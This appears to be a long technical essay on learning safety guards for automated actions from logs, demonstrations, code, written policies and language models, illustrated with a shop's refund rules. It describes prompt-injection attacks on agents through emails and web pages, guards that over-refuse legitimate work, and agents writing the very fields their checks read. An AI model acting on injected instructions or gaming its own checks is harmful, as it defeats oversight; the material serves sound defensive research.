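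A false failure can make a guard too strict. Suppose a voucher refund fails because the till loses its connection, and the shop records it as unsafe. If the refund met every other condition, the learner will conclude that customers must have paid by card. The shop will then refuse valid refunds to customers who paid by voucher, which is annoying but usually less harmful than a false success that removes the scan condition.

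A hidden condition can mislead the learner even when the label is correct. Suppose a €60 refund on day 20 turns out to be unsafe because the customer had an open chargeback. The refund breaks only the 14-day limit, so it looks like a near miss. The learner will make that limit permanent and refuse case B, while customers with open chargebacks can still get refunds before day 14.

Researchers who build skills from agents' runs try to reduce such errors in different ways. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) uses the benchmark's result for each run instead of the agent's own assessment. *Trace2Skill* (2026) investigates each failure by comparing the output with the correct answer and testing possible corrections. It discards failures it can't explain.

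Discarding unexplained failures is sensible when most of them are random accidents. But the shop's records couldn't explain a failure in case D either, and discarding it would remove the only sign of the missing chargeback column. A shop should send unexplained failures to someone who can look outside the log.

### Tests of irreversible actions

A shop can't deliberately pay hundreds of unsafe refunds to find the limits of its guard, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, shouldn't be tested even once. The usual alternative is to test in a simulator, or in a copy of the real system with a fake payment service.

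Building a simulated environment for tests is often difficult. Dinella and colleagues tried to infer preconditions for 126,699 Java methods and succeeded for about 14%. Most failures occurred because the test generator, EvoSuite, couldn't create the objects, files or other surroundings that a method needed. A bank would be much harder to simulate.

A simulator also contains only the dangers its designers thought of. The shop could run all ten refund tests in a copy of its system without losing money, and it would arrive at the guard "scanned back, and at most 30 days since delivery". But simulated customers don't open chargebacks unless someone programs them to, so the guard would still accept case D however many more tests the shop ran in the same simulator.

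Small live tests are sometimes possible. If the shop uses €1 refunds, the four failures in its ten tests cost €4 instead of €200. This works only if the amount isn't part of the rule, and some actions, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, have no smaller version to test.

A random live trial would be more likely to reveal the missing column. Suppose the program pays 59 randomly chosen requests that meet all four conditions, the tightest guard, without a clerk checking them first. If 5% of such customers have an open chargeback, there is a 95% chance that at least one payment will go wrong. At €40 per refund, the expected loss is about €118. A loss on any of these refunds would rule out all 16 guards and give the designer a reason to look for an unrecorded cause.

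The trial can reveal the chargebacks because it uses real customers, whose hidden circumstances vary, while the ten planned tests all started from an order without a chargeback. The shop would have to wait up to 60 days for the bank to report the last disputes. It would also have to accept about three bad payments, which is reasonable for €40 refunds but not for actions where a single failure would be disastrous.

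## Inferring limits from what a demonstrator avoided

In a live trial, a shop discovers a missing rule by breaking it. A shop that can't accept even three bad payments may still learn some of its limits from successful runs, if it knows what its clerks were trying to achieve. Suppose a customer wants a refund for an item that nobody has scanned. The clerk could pay at once, which takes one minute, or have the warehouse find and scan the parcel first, which takes three. If she wants to clear her queue quickly but always waits for the scan, something probably forbids her from paying at once.

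Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. It requires a record of the steps in each run and a reward, a number that measures how well a run serves the demonstrator's goal. The demonstrator is the person or program that produced the run. The method also assumes that the demonstrator pursues this goal efficiently. This extra assumption can help distinguish between guards that fit the same successful runs.

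### The likelihood of a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. A trajectory $\xi$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, $R(\xi)$ is its reward, and $C$ is a set of forbidden states or actions. They assume that

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } C \text{ permits } \xi \\ 0 & \text{if } C \text{ forbids } \xi, \end{cases}$$

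where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. A constraint that forbids a demonstrated trajectory gives the data a likelihood of zero. A constraint that forbids an unused one removes a term from $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The effect is largest for unused trajectories with a high reward.

If the clerk's reward is minus the number of minutes, her two routes have rewards of −1 and −3. Without a constraint, she would choose the longer route with probability

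$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-1}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.119,$$

or 11.9% of the time. Three detours in a row would have a probability of $0.119^3$, about 0.0017. If a rule forbids the shorter route, their probability is 1, so the three runs are about 590 times likelier with the rule than without it.

This figure depends heavily on how closely the clerk is assumed to follow her goal. Scobee and Sastry's model multiplies the reward by a factor $\beta$, which the calculation above sets to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio falls to 11, and with $\beta = 3$ it rises to 66 million. Recording the times in seconds without adjusting $\beta$ would multiply every reward by 60, even though the clerk's behavior would be the same.

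Still, the method can distinguish between two conditions that the six logged refunds support equally. If clerks take extra steps to get a scan but never to get a card payment, only the scan seems to be required.

### When to stop adding constraints

Forbidding an unused trajectory never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, so a learner that may choose any constraint will forbid everything the clerk didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time. At each step they choose the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the next one would improve the fit by too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted runs. When all the demonstrations follow one route, this divergence is the negative logarithm of that route's predicted probability.

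Suppose the clerk could also post a cheque, which is safe but takes six minutes.

| Forbidden routes | Predicted probability of the three-minute route | Divergence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 2.13 | |
| Paying at once | 95.3% | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Paying at once, posting a cheque | 100% | 0 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the learner forbids immediate payment and stops before forbidding cheques. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the size of the constraint set instead of a threshold. Both methods require someone to choose a number that isn't in the log.

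Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated agent had to cross from one corner to another by a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the method found real constraints on states, actions and features of the terrain. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the observed paths closely while inferring many constraints that did not exist.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found enough of the obstacle to predict that people would avoid all of it, but it also marked three patches of open floor as forbidden. It made these errors even though the researchers had made the task easier by learning the walkers' ordinary preferences from earlier walks through the empty space. The method can also find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one hurried clerk paid without a scan,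 the method would miss the scan rule, and the tightest guard would also lose it.

### States that can be proved unsafe

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, make the stronger assumption that a demonstration is optimal among the safe ways to do a task. This supports a stronger conclusion, that every trajectory that scores better on the same objective and satisfies the known constraints must violate an unknown one. Their method generates such trajectories from a model of how the robot moves, without running them.

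A path that scores better on the demonstrator's objective than the demonstrated one must contain at least one unsafe state, but it doesn't show which, just as a failure that breaks several conditions doesn't show which one was necessary. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and look for ways to label them so that every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every better-scoring path contains an unsafe cell. To test a cell, they label it safe and check whether any consistent labelling remains. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

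A 5-by-5 grid has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain after demonstrations of paths around a U-shaped obstacle.

| Demonstrations | Safe paths only | Safe paths and inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The reduction from 256 sets to 3 comes entirely from the assumption about the demonstrator's goal. The last three sets differ on two cells, and no further task of this kind could distinguish them, because no path that would serve that goal better goes through just one of the two cells.

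In general, if the robot moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in each step, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. A path that goes deeper crosses other unsafe states first, and those could explain why the demonstrator avoided it. Proving a complete shell of this thickness unsafe would be enough for a robot, which can't jump over it. But a refund request can arrive on day 200 without passing through day 31, so a shop would need some other reason to extend the limit to later days.

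The proof also weakens quickly when demonstrators are inefficient. If a demonstration's cost $c$ may be up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum, only trajectories that cost less than $c/(1+\delta)$ are certainly unsafe. If a clerk may take up to three times as long as necessary, the clerk's record doesn't prove that the one-minute payment is unsafe. In a driving simulator with human drivers, Chou and colleagues assumed that paths were unsafe if their cost was more than 10% below a demonstration's, and they gave paths closer in cost a lower probability of being unsafe. The error was the largest in any of their experiments.

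*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) treats a state as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe only if it has that label under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. All other states are undecided, and a guard that reports them that way reflects the uncertainty better than one that gives a single best guess.

### Several tasks with one shared rule

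Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed by definition. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain that a single task makes this worse, because a demonstrator with one goal visits only a small part of the available space and the learner may forbid everything else.

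Their remedy is to combine tasks that have different rewards but the same safety rule. A clerk who wants to save time and one who wants to save bank fees will be tempted by different shortcuts. If one of them takes a step safely, the shared rule can't forbid it, even if the other never takes it.

Kim and colleagues set this up as a game between two players. For each task, the first player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The second then chooses the constraint that most penalises this behaviour relative to what the experts did, and the two repeat the process. In single-task tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line. The researchers had allowed only linear constraints on the relevant quantity, so the form of the rule was set in advance.

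In a harder test, the robot had ten tasks in a maze, each with its own start and goal, and the learner had to infer the walls from the experts' paths. A constraint learned from one task contained walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

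Exact recovery requires much more data. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is unique, apart from its scale, if there are as many distinct expert policies (rules for choosing actions) as combinations of state and action. The constraint must also have prevented a better result in each policy's task, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that is 648 policies.

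Kim and colleagues consider this goal too strong. They instead guarantee that future tasks will be safe on average if they come from the same source as the training tasks. That is reasonable for a robot with a stable set of chores, but less so for a shop where removing the clerk changes the mix of requests.

### Demonstrators with unknown goals

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards, which is useful when a shop doesn't know its clerks' goals well enough to write down a reward. Each demonstrated policy is represented by its average totals of certain features, such as time spent above a given speed. If the costs are linear in these features and the rule limits the expected total cost, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, so the learner can accept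 every policy whose averages lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' averages.

This method is closely related to the tightest guard. Its guarantee requires only that the demonstrations be safe, and no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The demonstrators need to be efficient only for the proof that the set eventually grows large enough to contain the best safe policy. In effect, Lindner and colleagues get a firmer guarantee by giving up the negative evidence.

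They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with 100 random seeds, and on a simulated road junction. The policies it returned were consistently safe, even when the learner had seen only left and right turns and then had to drive straight ahead. With about 200 driving demonstrations, the policies also performed well. Sometimes the program couldn't find an acceptable policy, so the car waited in front of the junction. Methods that turned the demonstrations into a reward usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

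Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The guarantee also applies only to averages, which is a problem for the shop. If branches that pay 2% and 6% of their refunds without a scan are both within the company's limit on losses, so is a branch that pays 4%. But a program can't use this to decide whether to pay the refund in case C.

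### What the inferred limit represents

Even a perfect learner may infer a different rule from the one the demonstrator followed. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the states where failure has happened from the larger set of states where it has become inevitable. An expert who avoids the first set must also avoid the second, so a rule against entering either set leads to the same behaviour. In their example, a driver who never hits a tree also never drives towards one too fast to stop.

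The larger set depends on the vehicle, so a limit learned from a car with good brakes would let a heavy truck get too close to the trees. The shop could make the same mistake if its clerks often pay before checking for the parcel because they can cancel a payment within an hour. Every run might end well, but a program that copied this order with instant, final payments would lose money whenever the parcel was missing.

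*Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) considers a robot whose software changes a planned action when it would break a safety limit. An observer who sees the planned action, the corrected action and the state can sometimes work out the limit from one observation. The limit must have affected the action, and the observer must already know its mathematical form. For one common form, a quadratic barrier, the answer is unique. A shop's log rarely records the action a clerk first planned, although a payment form that rejects an entry could record it.

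*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the form of the constraint or how the system moves. It learns a model of the system's movement from safe demonstrations, uses the model to generate nearby trajectories with higher rewards, and treats those trajectories as violations. In simulated robot tasks, this gave safer results than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. The main version assumes that the reward is known and that demonstrators couldn't improve their runs through small changes without breaking the constraint. An error in the learned model could also produce a false violation. For example, if a program's model wrongly predicts that a till can credit vouchers in one minute, the program may infer that a rule forbids voucher refunds.

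### Other reasons for a detour

The ratio of 590 compares a clerk bound by a rule with one who is free, efficient and aware of both routes. It does not cover a clerk who takes the longer route out of habit or has never heard of the shorter one. That clerk also takes the longer route every time, so the three runs are exactly as likely as under a rule.

Suppose that, before seeing the runs, the designer gives a 1% chance to a rule, 10% to habit or ignorance, and 89% to a free and efficient clerk. After three detours, the chance of a rule is still only 9%, and the chance of habit or ignorance is 90%. Further detours cannot raise the chance of a rule above one in 11. Telling the clerk about the quick route and asking why she doesn't use it would be much more informative, and wouldn't require the shop to pay any unsafe refunds.

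A misstated goal has a similar effect. Suppose the three-minute route is a phone call to offer an exchange, and clerks earn a bonus for each exchange that is worth three minutes to them. The call then has a true reward of 0, compared with −1 for paying at once, and clerks choose it 73% of the time without a rule. Three calls are only 2.6 times more likely under a rule than without one, but a learner that counts only minutes would still calculate a ratio of 590.

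Demonstrators can also avoid a good route because their equipment doesn't allow it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies demonstrators who are competent but limited by their controls, such as a joystick that requires switching between modes to move a robot arm. The clerks at the two shop branches whose tills couldn't credit vouchers were limited in the same way. They consistently avoided voucher refunds, but a program with a direct connection to the store-credit system doesn't need to.

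El Yadouni and Li's logs contain many calls that could be removed, so efficiency is an especially poor assumption for language-model agents. A learner that assumed efficient agents would treat many of those calls as required, though it would also keep a useful chargeback lookup for the same reason.

### Dangers off the attractive routes

Imaginary constraints mostly cause false refusals, but missing a real one can cause false acceptances. The learner will miss any danger that the demonstrator had no reason to approach. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, a rule forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent was heading right and would hardly ever have made that move, so the method never inferred the rule. Likewise, Chou and colleagues' method can't learn parts of an obstacle beside a long straight edge, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

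In the shop, the learner might similarly fail to forbid refunds to a different card from the one the customer used, which are a common way to commit fraud. Suppose such a refund takes a clerk five minutes because she must type in the new details, while a refund to the original card takes one minute. She would then choose the slower refund only 1.8% of the time even if it were allowed. Forbidding it improves the fit by about 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the learner leaves it permitted.

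Once the shop automates its refunds, entering new card details takes no longer than using the old ones. Speed then no longer favors using the old details, which is the safe choice, and the clerks' records contain almost no evidence that entering new ones is dangerous.

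## Guards from code, written policy and language models

A sentence in the shop's refund policy, such as "refunds go back to the original card", would rule out refunds to new card details, which the clerks' records can't do. The shop may also have the code of the program that pays refunds, and it can ask a language model trained on many other shops' policies. Each of these sources can supply conditions that no number of successful runs would reveal, but it can also supply wrong ones, and the log is often too small to show that they are wrong.

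### Conditions calculated from code

If the shop has a program's code and a written statement of which outcomes are bad, software can calculate a guard without running the program. Kafle, Gange and colleagues (2018), in *Precondition Inference via Partitioning of Initial States*, explain their method with a short loop:

```
while (a >= 1) { a = a - 1; b = b - 1; }
assert(b >= 0);
```

The loop subtracts 1 from both numbers until $a$ is zero or less, and the last line treats a negative $b$ as an error. For example, $a$ could be the number of €1 refunds waiting at a shop and $b$ the balance of the account that pays them.

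The method keeps two sets of starting values. One contains every value that might lead to a safe ending, and the other contains every value that might lead to an error. Either set may also include values that don't belong in it. A value that is only in the first set therefore can't lead to an error, and a value that is only in the second can't lead to a safe ending. Values in both sets are undecided, so the method runs again on those alone.

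| Round | Starts examined | Might end safely | Might end in an error | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | $b \geq 0$ | $b < 0$ or $a \geq 1$ | $b \geq 0$ and $a \geq 1$ |
| 2 | $b \geq 0$ and $a \geq 1$ | $b \geq a$ | $a > b$ | none |

The safe starts from the two rounds together give the guard

$$(a \leq 0 \wedge b \geq 0) \vee (a \geq 1 \wedge b \geq a).$$

The balance must cover the waiting refunds, and it must not be negative if none are waiting. No undecided starts remain, so this guard is sound and complete.

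Two techniques narrow the sets in each round. The software makes separate copies of the loop for different cases, which allows the answer to contain an "or". It also works forward from the start and backward from each possible end. Working forward shows only that $a \geq 1$ inside the loop, and working backward from a safe end shows only that $b \geq 1$. Combining the two directions gives $b \geq a$. A sound learner can't efficiently learn from successful runs a limit that relates two numbers, but the code gives this one exactly without any runs.

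No method can find the exact guard for every program, so some starts may stay undecided. If the analysis stops early, the starts already classified as safe still can't lead to an error, although the program might run forever on some of them. *Transformation-Enabled Precondition Inference* (Kafle, Gange and colleagues, 2021) tested a refined version on software verification benchmarks. The refined version found useful preconditions in slightly more cases than earlier methods, and exact ones in some cases.

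The method can avoid only errors that someone has specified. Kafle and colleagues note that it ignores buffer overflows and floating-point exceptions unless the user marks them as errors. The Ariane 5 failure began with an unprotected overflow, which an analysis like this would have missed unless someone had marked that kind of overflow as an error.

For the shop's refunds, the larger problem is that half of the action happens inside a bank, and the analyser has no code for that half. If it assumes that the bank might do anything, every refund might end badly, so the guard refuses them all. Someone could write a model of the bank instead, but if they forget chargebacks, the guard will accept case D. The shop would also have to define "paid twice" as an error, which nobody has done. Code analysis can still supply the local part of a guard, such as a check that the account covers the payment.

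### Deny rules transcribed from a written policy

A manager can forbid refunds during a chargeback without knowing how the bank's software works. But someone then has to turn the written policy into conditions a program can test, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that this often goes wrong.

The two researchers used five public access-control policies, each with a prose description and a set of formal rules that determine whether any possible request is permitted. One researcher read only the prose and wrote each apparent prohibition as a deny clause, which refuses every request that matches it. Three Claude models did the same without seeing the formal rules or any results. The researchers then checked each clause against every request that the formal rules permit, and counted it as faulty if it blocked any of them.

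The table counts clauses based on explicit restrictions, such as "only X may do Y". Only two of the policies contain such restrictions, those of an electronic-document service and a workforce-management system. For these two policies, the last two columns show the share of permitted requests that each writer's full set of clauses would have blocked.

| Writer | Faulty clauses | Document service: permitted requests blocked | Workforce system: permitted requests blocked |
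|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The three models wrote 109 clauses, of which 63 were faulty. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati call the faulty clauses unsound, but in a guard these clauses would cause false refusals rather than false acceptances.

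Most of the mistakes arise because an author who writes "only" usually means only within that section, while a request is permitted if any rule in the whole policy allows it. For example, one rule in the document policy lets only the sales department send, view and search invoices, but another lets auditors at the same bank read them. All four writers turned the first rule into a clause that blocked permitted requests. Across the faulty clauses, 97% of the counterexamples were requests that other rules permitted, and 86% were requests that only rules in other subsections permitted. Limiting each clause to the organisation named in its section heading would have repaired only 11 of the 79 faulty clauses.

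A shop's handbook could easily have the same problem. Its returns section might limit refunds to scanned items, while a later section lets customers keep anything that cost up to €10. A clause based only on the first section would block every refund for an item the customer may keep.

Spot checks can easily miss such clauses. If a clause wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has a 51% chance of including none of them. Checking all the clauses against every request took about a tenth of a second on an old laptop, so there is little reason to sample when the requests can be listed.

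The audit also found that 12 of the models' 113 clauses matched no request. One kind restricted registered private receivers of documents, but every private receiver in the data was unregistered. A clause that matches no request can't block anything wrongly, so it passes the main check, but a manager who sees it in the list may believe it protects something.

Measuring only one kind of mistake can make a bad set of clauses look good. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati placed the researcher's clauses in front of a trained model that approved or refused requests. On the document policy, the unchecked clauses reduced the share of forbidden requests that got through from 30% to 8%, but the system refused 54% of permitted requests. The checked clauses added no false refusals, yet a test that counted only unsafe approvals would still have favoured the unchecked set.

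The audit assumes the formal rules are correct. In a real company, the sentence might be right and the formal rule too permissive, for example if nobody had meant auditors to see invoices. Many shops also have no formal rules to check against, but they do have a log. A successful refund that a clause would have blocked is good evidence that the clause is too broad. One €8 refund for an item the customer kept would show that the handbook had been misread, but the shop's log of six refunds doesn't include one.

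### Policies without a third answer

Rules mined from access logs normally produce a decision for every request. A shop might instead want to pay some refunds automatically, refuse others automatically and send the rest to a clerk.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried to build a rule set that could permit a request, deny it or leave it undecided. They first took the output of a standard mining method and treated unmatched requests as undecided. The remaining rules covered less than 5% of requests and never denied any. They then ranked permit and deny rules together by the number of supporting records and kept the top 100, 300 or 1,000. In all 12 tests, only deny rules made the list, because most possible requests in these policies are forbidden and the deny rules therefore had far more support. Taking rules alternately from the two groups kept both kinds in every test.

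A log of successful refunds would produce the reverse problem, because every rule mined from it would be a permit rule.

### Rules proposed by a language model

The shop's log gives no basis for treating "item scanned back" and "paid by card" differently, but a language model can use the meaning of the column headings. It would probably keep the first condition, since shops want their goods back, and flag the second as possibly unnecessary. It might also mention chargebacks, although the log has no column for them.

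Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, let a model propose rules for an agent but leave their adoption to separate checks. The system works in five steps:

1. A small language model converts each of the agent's actions into a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient, the type of data and the authorisation. Each field has a limited list of values.
2. After each batch of actions, the system receives the right answers for some of them. A larger model then proposes changes to the rules that would repair the mistakes.
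3. A verifier rejects the proposal if any rule is invalid, or if an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could both apply to the same record.
4. The system tests the surviving proposals on past cases and chooses one that repairs mistakes without spoiling too many earlier correct answers.
5. Each rule takes effect only when enough labelled cases support it, and loses its effect if later cases contradict it.

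In the experiments, the last step requires the median estimate of a rule's error rate to be below 5%. To pass, a rule needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. After 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, there is still nearly an even chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 such cases under the same formula.

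Some of the supporting cases may be the ones the model used to write the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evidence look better than it is, and suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule exists. A shop that makes irreversible payments should probably do that, even though its rules would take effect later.

The researchers tested *VEPA* on recorded agent runs from three safety and security benchmarks. The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here combines performance on safe and unsafe actions. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, *VEPA* scored 0.86 and the best rival 0.80 on the actions that *VEPA*'s rules covered. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels, the scores were 0.81 and 0.77. By the end of the separate tests, *VEPA*'s rules covered between 80% and 89% of new actions.

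Removing the verifier lowered F1 the most, by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. The model's unchecked proposals were evidently a large source of error. But F1 gives equal weight to false acceptances and false refusals, so these scores don't show how many unsafe actions the rules allowed.

### A solver and a list of forbidden outcomes

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger check to protect agents from prompt injection in emails and web pages. It also converts each proposed action into a record with a limited set of values. The record includes whether the task permits the tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source and whether the user still has to approve something.

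A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and examples of attacks that got through. People write the safety assertions, such as a ban on sending data out on the instructions of untrusted text. A solver called Z3 then searches for a record $r$ and a decision $v$ that satisfy

$$\text{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r,v) \wedge \neg A(r,v),$$

where $\text{Domain}(r)$ means that the record has legal values, $P(r,v)$ that the rules give decision $v$, and $A(r,v)$ that the decision respects the assertion. Any solution is a counterexample, and the model has to revise its rules. If there is none, the rules respect the assertion for every possible record. Human reviewers then examine the rules before anyone uses them.

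Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of simulated office, banking and similar tasks. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases for all four models when the rules had been built for the same benchmark. They also applied each set of rules to the other benchmark. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| Benchmark and measure | No guard | Rules built for this benchmark | Rules built for the other |
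|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

The transferred rules blocked every attack but also most of the legitimate work. This is better than letting attacks through, though a shop would soon switch off a program that refused most valid refunds.

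The choice of model to write the rules also affects how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. In another test without human review, three models each wrote rules from the same training data. Attack success stayed below 1% with all three sets of rules, but the agent completed only 28% of ordinary tasks with one set and 53% with another.

### What the checks can't establish

*VEPA*'s verifier compares rules only with each other, but soundness depends on how they compare with the safe set. The shop could write any of its 16 candidate guards as one "allow" rule and a few "refuse" rules that don't overlap it. All 16 would pass, including "always", which needs no refuse rules, so the verifier can't help the shop choose among them.

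If the manager wrote the assertion "never pay for an item that hasn't been scanned", *ActGov*'s solver would reject the eight guards without a scan condition. But the manager would supply the information, and the solver would only apply it consistently. The manager couldn't write an assertion about chargebacks until the record had a field for them.

Counting supporting cases doesn't show that a rule is safe either. Suppose the log grows to 26 refunds, all clean and none later than day 14, and a model proposes refunding any scanned item up to day 60. All 26 refunds support the rule, twice the number that *VEPA* requires. The rule would still pay unsafe refunds from day 31 to day 60, because the supporting cases cover only the days that clerks had already tried.

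If a failure then occurs in case D, its record will look the same as those of successful refunds. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the model to report when the available fields can't separate two cases with opposite labels. This is sensible, but their system can't add the missing field because its list of fields is fixed.

Both systems also depend on a language model to fill in at least some of the fields, and their guarantees cover only the steps after that. Missing information can also make a rule give the wrong result. In *VEPA*'s rule language, "unknown" is an ordinary value, so a rule that pays when the chargeback status is "not open" would also pay when the bank's website is down and the status is unknown. The rule has to exclude "unknown" explicitly. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured a similar effect on a policy they had invented. When they removed some attributes from the requests,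 the deny clauses did not match 60% of the requests they should have blocked.

### Telling mechanical rules from judgements

A program can check whether the shop has scanned a returned item, but deciding whether the item is in good condition takes judgement. A language model might turn the requirement of good condition into a test that the "condition" field isn't empty, which would run without errors but accept a broken lamp.

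Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) to sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgement. Agreement between models, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions taken from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act.

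The direction of the errors also changed with the material. On the regulations, GPT-4o classified only 1% of the judgement conditions as mechanical, the lowest rate of the four models. On the 73 conditions in a working credit agent's rules, it classified 71% of the judgement conditions as mechanical, the highest rate. The other three models also made this unsafe error more often on the credit agent's rules, at rates between 29% and 62%.

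Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. A program can read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only confirm that the agent had recorded consent. The shop would have the same problem if its refund program set "item returned" to "yes" whenever a customer claimed to have posted the parcel.

Asking several models doesn't solve this if they share the mistake. All four models classified 41 of the credit agent's conditions as mechanical, but seven of those needed judgement. Rhodes then tried a stricter method that generates a check for each condition. A check passes only if it reads fields the agent can't write, responds when their values change, and gives the same result after neutral rewording. The method accepted 20 conditions, of which three needed judgement, so the error rate fell only from 17% to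 15%.

The evidence on agent rules is thin, with only 24 judgement conditions from one company, and some of the models are old. But a newer reasoning model added later classified 92% of those conditions as mechanical, so newer models may not be better at this. The rule about fields the agent can't write is useful whatever the error rates are, and a designer can apply it without using a model.

### Plausible conditions and correct ones

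Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's background knowledge is necessary because the number of possible rules grows too quickly to search. If several failures involve confidential files sent to different outside addresses, a model can recognise a broader rule about sending such files outside the organisation. Their results give this some support, since *VEPA* scored 0.79 with feedback on only 5% of actions, while RIPPER, a traditional rule learner using the same records, scored 0.74. But the scores varied considerably between runs, and *VEPA* has checks that RIPPER lacks, so the gain may not all come from the model's knowledge.

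The argument against relying on this knowledge is that it describes shops in general. A model might propose a 14-day limit because it has seen one in many policies. The latest refund in the log was on day 14, so the proposal would be consistent with every row, and the shop would refuse case B. A model that had mostly seen 60-day limits would make the more expensive mistake, which would also be consistent with the log. *ActGov*'s transferred rules show how badly conditions that suit one setting can fit another, even when every solver check has passed.

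Both arguments are right about different changes to a guard. If $c$ is a proposed condition and $g$ the existing guard, then

$$A(g \wedge c) \subseteq A(g).$$

Adding a condition to a guard can cause false refusals but never a new false acceptance. The shop could therefore add "no open chargeback" on a model's suggestion alone, once the program can read the bank's notices. Dropping "paid by card" widens the guard, so the shop first needs a successful test or the manager's word that voucher refunds are safe. A model's confident explanation isn't evidence of that, even though its suggestion is correct in this case.

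Both systems reflect this difference to some extent. Zhang and colleagues instruct their model to use evidence from attacks only to restrict the agent, and to derive new permissions only from trusted tasks. *VEPA* lets users require more evidence for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, although the experiments set the same requirement for both.

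## Replay checks, handing back and refusing to automate

Extra conditions make a guard safer, but too many would block every refund. Some requests will still be doubtful after the shop has used all its evidence. The program can pay them anyway or hand them to someone else, or the shop can decide not to automate the task. Agents that turn past runs into compiled procedures (fixed programs that run without a model choosing each step) constantly face this choice, and their designers have handled it in quite different ways.

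### When to hand a case back

Let $b$ be the benefit of acting when the action is safe, $h$ the harm when it is unsafe, and $q$ the chance that it is unsafe. If handing the case back brings no gain and no loss, acting is better when $(1-q)b > qh$, which means

$$q < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If a safe automatic refund gains the shop €2 and an unsafe one loses €200, the limit is 2/202, or about 1%. The same formula gives the 5% limit for a €40 refund, with $b = 2$ and $h = 38$. The loss is €38 instead of €40 because the shop saves the €2 cost of a review even when the refund goes wrong.

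The difficult part is estimating $q$. Suppose the log contains $n$ clean, independent refunds of the same kind as the new one. A designer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate the chance that the next refund fails as $1/(n+2)$, so 100 clean refunds would be enough. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit would need 302, slightly more than the 299 needed for a limit of 1%.

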